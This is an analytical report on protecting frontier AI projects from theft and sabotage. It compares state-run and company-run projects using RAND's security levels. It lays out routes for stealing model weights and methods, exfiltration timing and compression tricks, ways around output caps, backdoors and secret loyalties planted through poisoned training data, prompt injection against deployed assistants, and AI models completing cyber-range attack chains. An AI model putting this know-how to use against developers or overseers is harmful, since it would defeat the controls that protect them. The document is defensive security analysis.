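# Information security and sabotage risk in government-run and industry-run frontier AI projects

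## What must be protected, from whom, and who runs the projects

A frontier AI project builds artificial intelligence models that match or exceed the most capable ones that exist. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the best-known projects. Their models have commercial, scientific and military uses, so rival states have reason to steal them and to sabotage the projects that make them. Some people think frontier AI would be safer under government control, because governments have guarded nuclear and intelligence secrets for decades. Whether it would be safer depends on what a project has that is worth attacking, how capable the attackers are, and what government control would mean in practice.

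### What a project holds

The most concentrated asset is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Those prices are old, but weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training one. A thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the model before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Developers also can't see how a stolen copy is used. The US telecommunications agency NTIA makes a similar point about weights that developers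 release on purpose, noting that people who run a model on their own machines are hard to monitor for misuse.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can be applied to every model the thief builds afterwards, provided they also have the chips, data and engineers to use it. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have improved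 every language model they went on to train. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the core idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was small enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Source code contains insights in working form, and a full training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines. The same recipe often exists in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing one copy leaves the others exposed. Training data are less valuable to a thief. Developers scrape much of the material from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, so a rival can often get similar data. The method of selecting and cleaning the data may be worth more than the data, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it among the insights.

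Projects must also protect their data centres, the buildings full of processors where they train and run their models. Thieves want the files inside, but saboteurs have reason to target the building itself because it takes so much of a project's money. South Korea's plan for a state-backed frontier project sets aside 4.7 trillion won, about five-sixths of it to buy 10,000 Nvidia processors (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

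### Theft and sabotage

Thieves steal protected data by copying it out of the place where it is kept, which security specialists call exfiltration. The original stays where it was, so the owner may never notice. Distillation gives a copier part of the same benefit without a break-in. The copier trains a new model on the target model's outputs, which reproduces some of the target's abilities without access to its weights.

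Sabotage means deliberately stopping, slowing or corrupting a project or its models. Crude forms, such as damage to a data centre's power supply, are obvious within minutes. Other forms are meant to stay hidden, such as planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour or access that a chosen trigger activates) or a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition in the model to serve a particular person or group).

Theft and sabotage suit different attackers. A thief gains a capability, whereas a saboteur only deprives someone else of one, which is still worth doing for a state that has fallen behind or fears what its rival is building. Nobody can recall leaked weights, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. After sabotage, a project can rebuild a damaged data centre or retrain a corrupted model, at great cost, but only if it knows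 something is wrong.

Thieves and saboteurs often use the same routes into a project. A project's attack surface is all the systems, people, buildings and suppliers through which an attacker could get in. An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, by choice or under pressure. A supply-chain attack goes through hardware, software or services that the target buys or reuses. Sabotage can also enable theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when triggered.

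The defences against theft and sabotage overlap less than the routes attackers use to get in. Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so limiting how much data can leave the building can make theft slow and conspicuous. That does little against a saboteur, who may need to bring in only a small change.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The common framework comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It grades attackers by skill, staff, money and time on a scale of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), and grades the protection of model weights on a scale of security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is defined by the ability to withstand attackers with the same number, so a system at SL3 can withstand OC3 attackers.

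| Grade | Attackers (OC): resources for one operation | Typical cases | Protection (SL): what the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | Likely thwart amateur attempts |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
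| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely thwart syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions |
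| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure decades in the making | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations |

The grades describe operations, so a country can appear at more than one of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. Whether a project is safe from China therefore depends on how badly Chinese leaders want what it has. A government that came to see frontier AI as decisive would presumably move it near the top of its list of targets, which is why so much of the argument about security concerns the last row of the table.

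The scale is also least certain in that row. RAND wrote that systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but for SL5 it wrote only that one could plausibly claim this. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) adopted RAND's term in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and began turning it into a standard for AI data centres.

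RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for keeping the weights behind an air gap outside production use. An air gap is the physical separation of a computer network from all outside networks. The benchmark also calls for protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence material. American officials handle such material in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building made for the purpose.

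The scale has important limits for comparing companies with states. When RAND published it in 2024, it warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. The scale also counts people, which will become less informative as AI systems do more of the hacking. It covers the protection of weights against theft, copying or mimicry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added separate levels for insights in July 2026, and a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. RAND's threat model is mostly a foreign state working in secret, and RAND cautioned that organisations would find it much harder to protect themselves in countries whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

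Most important, neither set of levels rates resistance to sabotage. The 2024 study left out tampering with training data and, more broadly, the integrity and availability of models. The scale's ranking of attackers still applies to sabotage, since a thousand skilled people with a billion dollars can wreck things as well as copy them, but its ranking of defenses does not. Although some of those defenses, such as monitoring insiders, would hinder a saboteur, a project could meet every SL4 requirement and still lose months of work to a far weaker attacker who cut off its electricity.

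### From private company to government laboratory

A private firm owns and directs a company-run project, even if it sells to governments. A government owns or directs a state-run project, even if contractors do much of the work. Most real arrangements have some of both. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), a comparative study, sorts state involvement into four approaches:

- In outsourced provision, governments partner with firms to get public access to AI tools.
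- In networked collaboration, they build on public and non-profit research networks, independently of private industry.
- State-corporate fusion works through state investment funds and state-owned enterprises.
- With public options, governments create and run AI resources of their own alongside private ones.

In late 2026, the United States has several arrangements that fall between government-run and industry-run projects. The government directs the Genesis Mission, a science programme that uses technology supplied by companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. The government also sets expectations for work that companies direct themselves. Six companies signed an accord with the Trump administration in September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration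 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to aim for a first board-level review of compliance by the end of January 2027. The milestones CNA reported concern how models behave and how companies check them, and don't include protecting model weights from theft.

Other rules are stricter. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off all access to certain models because, it said, it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). In the United States, government part-ownership of AI companies has so far only been discussed. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies give the US government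 five per cent of their equity. The country's intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, also heads a coordinating body called the Super Intelligence Force. Its task, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, which is a more limited role than running a laboratory.

How much equity a government holds probably matters less for security than who vets the staff, who controls the buildings, and who can delay a product because the defences aren't ready. A strict contract might give a government a say in all of these without any shares, while a five per cent stake might give it none.

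Pooling is separate from ownership. A pooled project is one national project formed by merging the staff and computing power of several. Companies could merge their efforts under private control, and a government could run several competing laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses whether the West should have a single project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work).

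### Does any government train a frontier model itself?

As of late 2026 there is no public record of a government-run frontier AI project. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects, and its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 of them in 67 countries. Most of the new projects pay for infrastructure, and many of the governments that back a model adapt one that a foreign company has already released. In June 2026, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted 21 models trained from scratch, all of them far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Parameter count is a rough guide to ability, but a fortyfold gap strongly suggests a real difference.

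South Korea may come closest to changing this. Its project is due to begin in 2027, with the government investing, possibly through a special purpose company, and participating firms matching the public money. Nam quotes a vice minister on the choice between letting companies compete and pooling the country's resources. The companies told the ministry that reaching the frontier would require the new approach. But the stated aim is to compete with leading Chinese open models, and the government has not yet settled the project's structure.

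CNAS gives its index's coverage as a share of world output outside the United States and China, which suggests that the index omits both. It therefore can't settle the question for the two countries that matter most. The US government relies on company models for the Genesis Mission, which is consistent with its having no frontier model of its own but doesn't prove it. A secret programme would need many chips and engineers, which are hard to hide, but the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no such programme exists, since it would be designed to leave none.

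There is no state-run frontier project to inspect, so comparisons of government and industry ownership have to rely on stand-ins, chiefly nuclear weapons programmes and intelligence agencies, whose public records are incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that a ministry or a company is secure.

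RAND's scale can also overstate the security of a classified programme. Its SL5 benchmark borrows from the rules for top-secret material, so a programme that already follows those rules would score well partly for that reason. Yet RAND's own examples of severe breaches include breaches at several US intelligence agencies.

Comparing frontier models with state secrets can also mislead, because most state secrets have no customers. RAND assumed that frontier models must stay available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A laboratory that did not offer its models to outside users could isolate the weights more easily, whether a government or a company ran it.

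A comparison case also has to match the asset being protected. A record of keeping a weapon design secret is more relevant to protecting algorithmic insights than to protecting terabytes of weights in daily use, and it is barely relevant to whether a saboteur could stop the machines.

| Asset | What a thief gains | What a saboteur can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model to run at once, free of the developer's monitoring | Alter or destroy them, or plant a backdoor or secret loyalty |
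| Algorithmic insights | Better or cheaper models for years, given chips and engineers | Mislead researchers with false results |
| Code | Methods in ready-to-use form | Insert faults that spoil training or open a way in |
| Training data | Often little, since much of it is public or for sale | Corrupt what the model learns |
| Data centres | Access to the files inside | Halt or slow training and use |

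## How model weights are stolen and what prevents it

Copies of a model's weights soon exist in many places. Developers train the model on a cluster of thousands of processors, which saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that engineers can restart the run after a crash. The finished weights go into storage. Engineers then load copies onto research machines for further training and experiments, onto servers for the company's staff, and onto the servers that answer customers. Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own machines. RAND built its 2024 benchmarks around these settings, all of which need protection.

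Stray copies of model weights accumulate during development, and a thief needs only the least protected one. Checkpoints are kept after the training run ends, backups sit on servers that few people watch, and researchers make temporary copies and forget to delete them. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that some developers' staff still kept weights on their laptops, but that the practice would probably fade.

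A thief who steals an encrypted copy of the weights can't use it without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and it keeps them in memory while the model runs. In January 2024 security researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read what another had left in a graphics processor's memory. According to RAND, that could include model weights.

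### RAND's 38 routes

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of them, though mostly against other kinds of target. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation using each route was to succeed, on a scale from 1 (at most a 20 per cent chance) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). The table gives the range of scores in each category for criminals and insiders (OC3), ordinary state operations (OC4) and top-priority state operations (OC5).

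| Category (number of routes) | What the attacker does | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | A documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploits software flaws to take control of a machine | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 | Spies used four unknown flaws against staff iPhones at Kaspersky, a security company |
| Taking credentials (4) | Tricks people out of passwords and keys, or guesses or finds them | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 | Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung |
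| Breaking the access system (4) | Defeats the encryption or the software that checks identity | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened its cipher machines |
| Going around the defences (3) | Finds a badly configured server, a forgotten copy or a neglected login | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 |
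| AI-specific routes (5) | Exploits AI software, or reconstructs a model from its answers | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 | Attackers slipped a malicious component into a test release of PyTorch, a common AI toolkit |
| Reaching isolated or private data (3) | Crosses an air gap, taps a line or picks up signals that equipment leaks | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 | The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that crossed air gaps on USB devices |
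| Physical access (7) | Enters the building, plants a device or takes the site by force | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 | Thieves posing as night cleaners bugged computers at a Japanese bank in London |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromises a supplier's product, code or access | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 | The SolarWinds hack affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon |
| People (5) | Bribes, threatens or plants staff, or gains leverage over the organisation | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

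Criminals and insiders have at least a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on 13 of the 38 routes for stealing model weights, ordinary state operations on 18 and top-priority state operations on 29. Most of the 13 use software flaws, stolen credentials, suppliers or recruited staff. A company that defends well against criminals has therefore closed many of the routes a state would try first, but far from all of them.

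A real theft usually combines several routes. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a known flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The attacker used the flaw to install a program that recorded the employee's keystrokes, captured a password and used it to reach sensitive company material. Each step was fairly ordinary, and only the last involved the company's own servers.

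States differ from criminals partly in how many zero-days they hold. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. One costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and an earlier RAND study found that the median zero-day stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after its discovery. A gang might have one or two, while a state might have fifty. RAND argues that an attacker with that many can defeat several layers of defence and the monitoring software. China also requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the company concerned.

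Some methods of stealing weights are realistic only for states. In RAND's table, nine methods score 1 for all attackers less capable than a state, but higher for at least one grade of state operation (the number given in RAND's text is eight). They include planting an agent as a job candidate, gaining financial leverage over the developer, armed break-ins, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. Many experts thought a side channel would be too slow to extract the weights, but it could extract the short key that decrypts them.

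The scores can easily overstate or understate the risk of theft. They are estimates for an average technology company at SL1, and a step counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if much remains to be done. A score of 5 is therefore far from an 80 per cent chance of stealing a frontier model. But each score covers a single operation, and the leading cyber powers can make many attempts. A step with a 30 per cent chance of success has about an 83 per cent chance of working at least once in five independent attempts. RAND's experts also agreed much less about states than about criminals.

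### AI systems as attackers

People did nearly all the hacking that informed the 2024 scores. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how far AI models can carry out an attack by themselves on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, called The Last Ones, models a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires the attacker to complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

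In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In a later round, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six on the first chain could be luck, but there is stronger evidence that models from two companies could complete the whole chain.

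The range begins with the attacker holding a foothold in the network, so the closest route on RAND's list is expanding illegitimate access. RAND scored that route 2 for an amateur, 3 for a lone professional and 5 for a criminal syndicate. An amateur with a model that can do 20 hours of expert work probably belongs closer to the syndicate, so the two lower scores now look too low. RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access), but not expanding illegitimate access or finding individual zero-days. Yet by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system, as Thiergart noted.

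State operations already scored 5 on the same route, so AI can hardly raise their score, but it can let states run more operations with the same staff.

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results are therefore roughly comparable with RAND's scores, which assume a lightly defended target, but they are weak evidence about a laboratory at SL3 or above. They also don't cover the physical and human routes to theft, where a model can't yet replace a person who enters the building.

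### How the defences work

Developers can start by keeping fewer copies, because every other defence depends on knowing where the weights are. At SL3, RAND recommends storing weights in a small number of central locations and making it impossible for researchers to make extra copies. Setting up a new data centre still requires a full copy, so several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each one. RAND suggests allowing at most 20 people to make such copies. Its experts disagreed about how few people should have any kind of access. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or impractical.

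The next defence is a narrow interface, meaning software that lets people use the weights without reading them. A customer sends text and gets text back. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model can send in data and receive the model's outputs and the corrections needed for training. It is hard to make sure that nobody can abuse a harmless-looking function. If a function returns one weight per request, for example, a program could call it a trillion times to copy the model. Many existing research tools don't provide this protection because they give the user full access to the weights.

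Limits on outgoing data guard against theft that the interface doesn't prevent. At SL3, a developer can let trusted researchers run any code they like on the weights, as long as very little data comes out. At SL4, the limit applies to every connection, and the developer enforces it with hardware, such as a cable that can't carry data faster than the limit allows. Hardware matters because an intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit that exists only in its software.

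Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. A sealed area of the processor creates the decryption key and never releases it. This area runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. It decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer, so someone who controls the rest of the server should see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI processors, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

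All of this depends on the hardware being genuine and unaltered. At SL4, RAND asks for audits of the code inside every device, automatic checks before a device can join the network, and single-purpose chips at each connection to the outside. A chip that can handle only requests for the model's answers gives an intruder much less to exploit than a general-purpose computer does.

The last step is to isolate the weights. At SL4 they sit in a protected setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre, with a few controlled connections to the outside. SL4 also calls for software inside the setup that constantly tries to contact the internet, so that the security team finds any hole in the isolation before an attacker does. At SL5 the copies that don't serve users move behind the air gap described earlier.

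Each level in the table includes everything required by the levels before it.

| Defence | SL1 and SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Servers only, no laptops; searches for stray copies | A few central locations | Only inside protected setups | Completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users |
| Narrow interfaces | Access for relevant staff with a physical security key | Reviewed software that hides the raw weights | Single-purpose hardware at every connection | Strict limits on any connection to the isolated network |
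| Limits on outgoing data | Logs of access | Cap on flexible research access, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | Hardware cap on all connections, for example 5% a year | Several people approve anything that leaves |
| Protection in use | None specific to weights | None specific to weights | Confidential computing, where available | Added protection against side channels |
| Hardware checks | Modern devices that block tampered code | Reviewed manufacturers | Audited devices, checked before they connect | Mathematical proof that key components work as designed |
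| Independent layers | None required | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The last row is RAND's proposed defence against zero-days. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after every other layer had failed. Two layers may stop an attacker with an occasional zero-day, but a state with dozens of them could get through both. These numbers, like the other benchmarks, come from expert judgement. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels, so the case for paying for eight layers is much less settled than the case for two.

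### How long two terabytes takes to leave

Limiting outgoing data can make model weights take much longer to steal. If a model has one trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes, its weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second, an intruder could copy them all in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, and so finish overnight. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 200 days.

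The theft could take less than two hundred days, because a thief may not need the whole file. Before sending the weights out, a thief can compress them by storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen, which preserves much of the model's performance. Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into specialised parts and uses only some of them for each word. RAND warned that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

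| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | Capped at 10 GB a day | Capped at 5% of the full weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 200 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit version, 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 50 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit version, 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12.5 days | 15 months |

The last column uses RAND's example limit for SL4, 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is 100 gigabytes for this model. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day allows more than 36 times as much over a year. RAND also advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, in case thieves find better ways to compress them. That would put this model's weights at 200 gigabytes at most and lower the limit to 10 gigabytes or less for the whole year.

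A cap also only delays theft, and the delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. RAND says that most of the skilled, persistent groups it considers, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years. An intruder who can stay hidden for two years can wait 200 days, although the model may be out of date by then.

Other thefts avoid the cap. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so someone who can reach the machine and leave with a disk doesn't need the network. The SL4 benchmark therefore bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near the weights and requires guards at every entrance. A cap around one data centre doesn't protect a backup in another. It also can't stop a thief from taking the decryption key, which is tiny, and using it on an encrypted copy stolen elsewhere. An intruder who only needs to use the model may run it where it is instead of taking it.

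RAND's experts disagreed sharply about caps on outbound data. Some called them a very useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, and others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both views make sense for different uses, since a research cluster has little reason to send out large amounts of data, while a public service does so constantly. At about four bytes per token, a cap of 100 gigabytes a year would allow some 68 million tokens a day, or 68,000 answers of a thousand tokens each. That might suit a small group of servers, but it is very little for a product with millions of users. A developer could give each group of servers its own copy of the model and its own allowance, but it would then have more copies to guard, and a thief who got into several groups could take a different piece of the model from each.

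### Why customers expose a model

Serving a model to the public undoes several defences at once. The developer has to put decrypted weights on many servers, often in several buildings, keep them online all day and accept input from strangers, some of it hostile. One attacker targeted MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' maths questions into computer code, and typed requests that made it produce code exposing private settings. RAND estimated that criminals would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success with attacks of this type against an average company.

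A model's answers also leak information about its weights, since every answer depends on them. In 2024 researchers used ordinary customer access to recover a small part of several OpenAI models, the table that links words to numbers. RAND's experts disagreed about how hard it would be to recover a whole model this way, with views ranging from very easy to obviously impossible, which suggests that nobody knew.

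For models that have to stay online, RAND recommended developing a device like the sealed modules that banks use for encryption keys. The weights would be loaded into the device, and its hardware would be able to output only the model's answers. In 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on reaching SL5, listed as an open question whether a developer could keep answering users at all at that security level.

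A state-run or private project could avoid much of this by having no public users. A company that did so would lose the income that pays for its next model, but a government can fund a model that earns nothing. This gives the state a security advantage, which comes from how the model is used rather than from any special skill at keeping secrets.

Under this arrangement, hospitals, schools, businesses and most of the civil service would have to do without the model or use a weaker one. If the government opened it to them, it would need many more servers, connections and unvetted users, and would face most of the same problems as the company. As a middle course, it could offer the model to officials on classified networks. This would exclude anonymous users, but the networks would still need monitoring. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks meant to be isolated detected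 unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. This is one person's account of other government systems, and it doesn't show how many of those events an attacker could have used, but it is a reason to doubt that such networks stay isolated without monitoring.

### Distillation

Public access also allows distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

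Distillation and weight theft can both narrow a rival's gap with the developer, but only theft gives the rival the original model, with all its abilities. The thief can also strip out the safety training. A company that distils has to pay for its own training run, and gets a new model that imitates the original on the kinds of question the company asked. The new model may lack abilities that those questions didn't cover. The company also has to keep querying the original, which gives the developer a chance to notice and close its account, whereas the developer can't cut off access to stolen weights.

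Distillation also requires different defences. Keeping fewer copies of the weights, confidential computing and security guards do not prevent it, because it uses answers that the developer willingly provides. A cap on output strict enough to prevent distillation would probably shut out ordinary customers too. Developers can limit how much each account may ask, look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and alter answers slightly to make them less useful for training. RAND includes such measures from SL3 upwards but considers them less reliable than most of its others. A company that spreads its questions over thousands of accounts can be hard to distinguish from ordinary customers.

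In 2024 RAND gave distillation only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success for criminals and for ordinary state operations, and said the estimate was likely to change quickly. The agencies' warning concerns companies rather than spies, which suggests that distillation has become easier or that the estimate was too low. It is harder to judge how much the copying has helped. A Chinese model may resemble an American one because of distillation, published research or its developers' own work, and an accusation from a rival government is not enough to tell these causes apart.

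Distillation is the threat that depends least on whether a government or a company runs frontier AI. If a ministry offered its model to the public, rivals could train on its answers, just as they can with a company's model, however well the ministry guarded the weights.

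## How methods and code leak through people

Stealing a company's methods requires moving far less data than stealing its weights. Two thousand pages of plain text, at about 3,000 characters a page, take up 6 megabytes, less than 1/300,000 the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing data, the weights would take 200 days to copy out, but the 2,000 pages would take less than a minute. Some methods can also be passed on without a file, since one person can speak about 4,500 words in a half-hour phone call, enough to explain a training method to another engineer in some detail.

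According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect:

- **Size.** One person can memorise a short idea but not a whole training system.
- **Access.** Some secrets can stay within a small team, while others are useless until many engineers apply them.
- **Location.** An insight may be in code, a slideshow, a chat channel or someone's head, and each place is open to different kinds of attack.
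- **Visibility.** Outsiders can't detect a subtle training trick, but they quickly noticed and copied the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

The study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most important secrets are also its bulkiest. An insight's value also fades, sometimes within weeks, as rivals find the same thing or something better.

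Developers can keep weights off laptops, as RAND recommends from level 2 up, but they can't easily restrict researchers' access to methods, because researchers spend their days reading code, changing it and discussing the results.

### RAND's 44 routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. They took 38 from the RAND study, altering some, and added six.

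| Category (number of routes) | How a method could leak |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (3) | An attacker takes over a researcher's laptop |
| Taking credentials (3) | One stolen login opens several code stores and chat channels |
| Breaking the access system (2) | An attacker defeats the encryption or identity checks |
| Going around the defences (2) | Someone finds an unprotected chat log, draft talk or abandoned experiment |
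| AI-specific routes (5) | A coding assistant shows code to an employee who has no right to see it |
| People (7) | A former employee passes on what they know |
| Reaching isolated or private data (9) | A hidden microphone picks up a research meeting |
| Physical access (9) | A stranger reads a screen in a café or steals a laptop at a conference |
| Supply chain (4) | A spy sets up a fake research partnership |

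Three of the new routes involve watching or listening, whether from outside the building, from inside it, or over someone's shoulder. Two more rely on people, through former employees or through elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets in seemingly ordinary conversation. The last is the tampering with training data described earlier.

Elicitation works well on researchers because they are used to discussing their work. A spy at a conference might pose as a colleague with a similar problem and ask which approaches have failed. Each answer may seem harmless, and the researcher may not know which details the company considers secret. Even a list of failed experiments is useful, because it helps a rival avoid repeating them.

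Watching people work can also be easy. In a 2016 experiment described in the study, testers tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Government buildings are vulnerable too. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and American intelligence did not find it until 1952.

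AI coding assistants add a newer risk. An assistant that can read all of a company's code has wider access than almost any employee, and it may reproduce one team's secret method in a suggestion to another. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that let outsiders extract code and passwords from private projects.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence, meaning spying through people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and software suppliers. These routes depend on the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill.

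These judgements come from a small group of twenty experts in May 2025, of whom three specialised in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. They rated each route as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. The ratings are a reasonable guide to where to look first, but not to how often each kind of leak happens.

### What each security level asks of an organisation

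The study sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five grades of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and a company must also meet a suitable security level for the weights. From ISL2 upwards, the main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need.

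| Level | What it asks of staff | How teams share methods | Equipment and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Any authenticated employee may be able to read any method | Software that detects intruders |
| ISL2 | Security training, exit procedures and a protected way to report concerns | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Encrypted devices under central control |
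| ISL3 | Background checks for relevant roles, monitoring of behaviour and random spot checks | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and logged transfers | No personal devices or USB drives for research |
| ISL4 | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, compulsory holidays and searches on leaving | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people to open the most sensitive material | Shielded rooms, no Wi-Fi, and an air gap around sensitive production systems |
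| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work, and possibly housing on site | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one | Buildings that meet the US standard for SCIFs, and separate suppliers for each compartment |

ISL4 makes holidays compulsory because someone hiding misuse often has to keep covering it up, and a stand-in may notice what is wrong.

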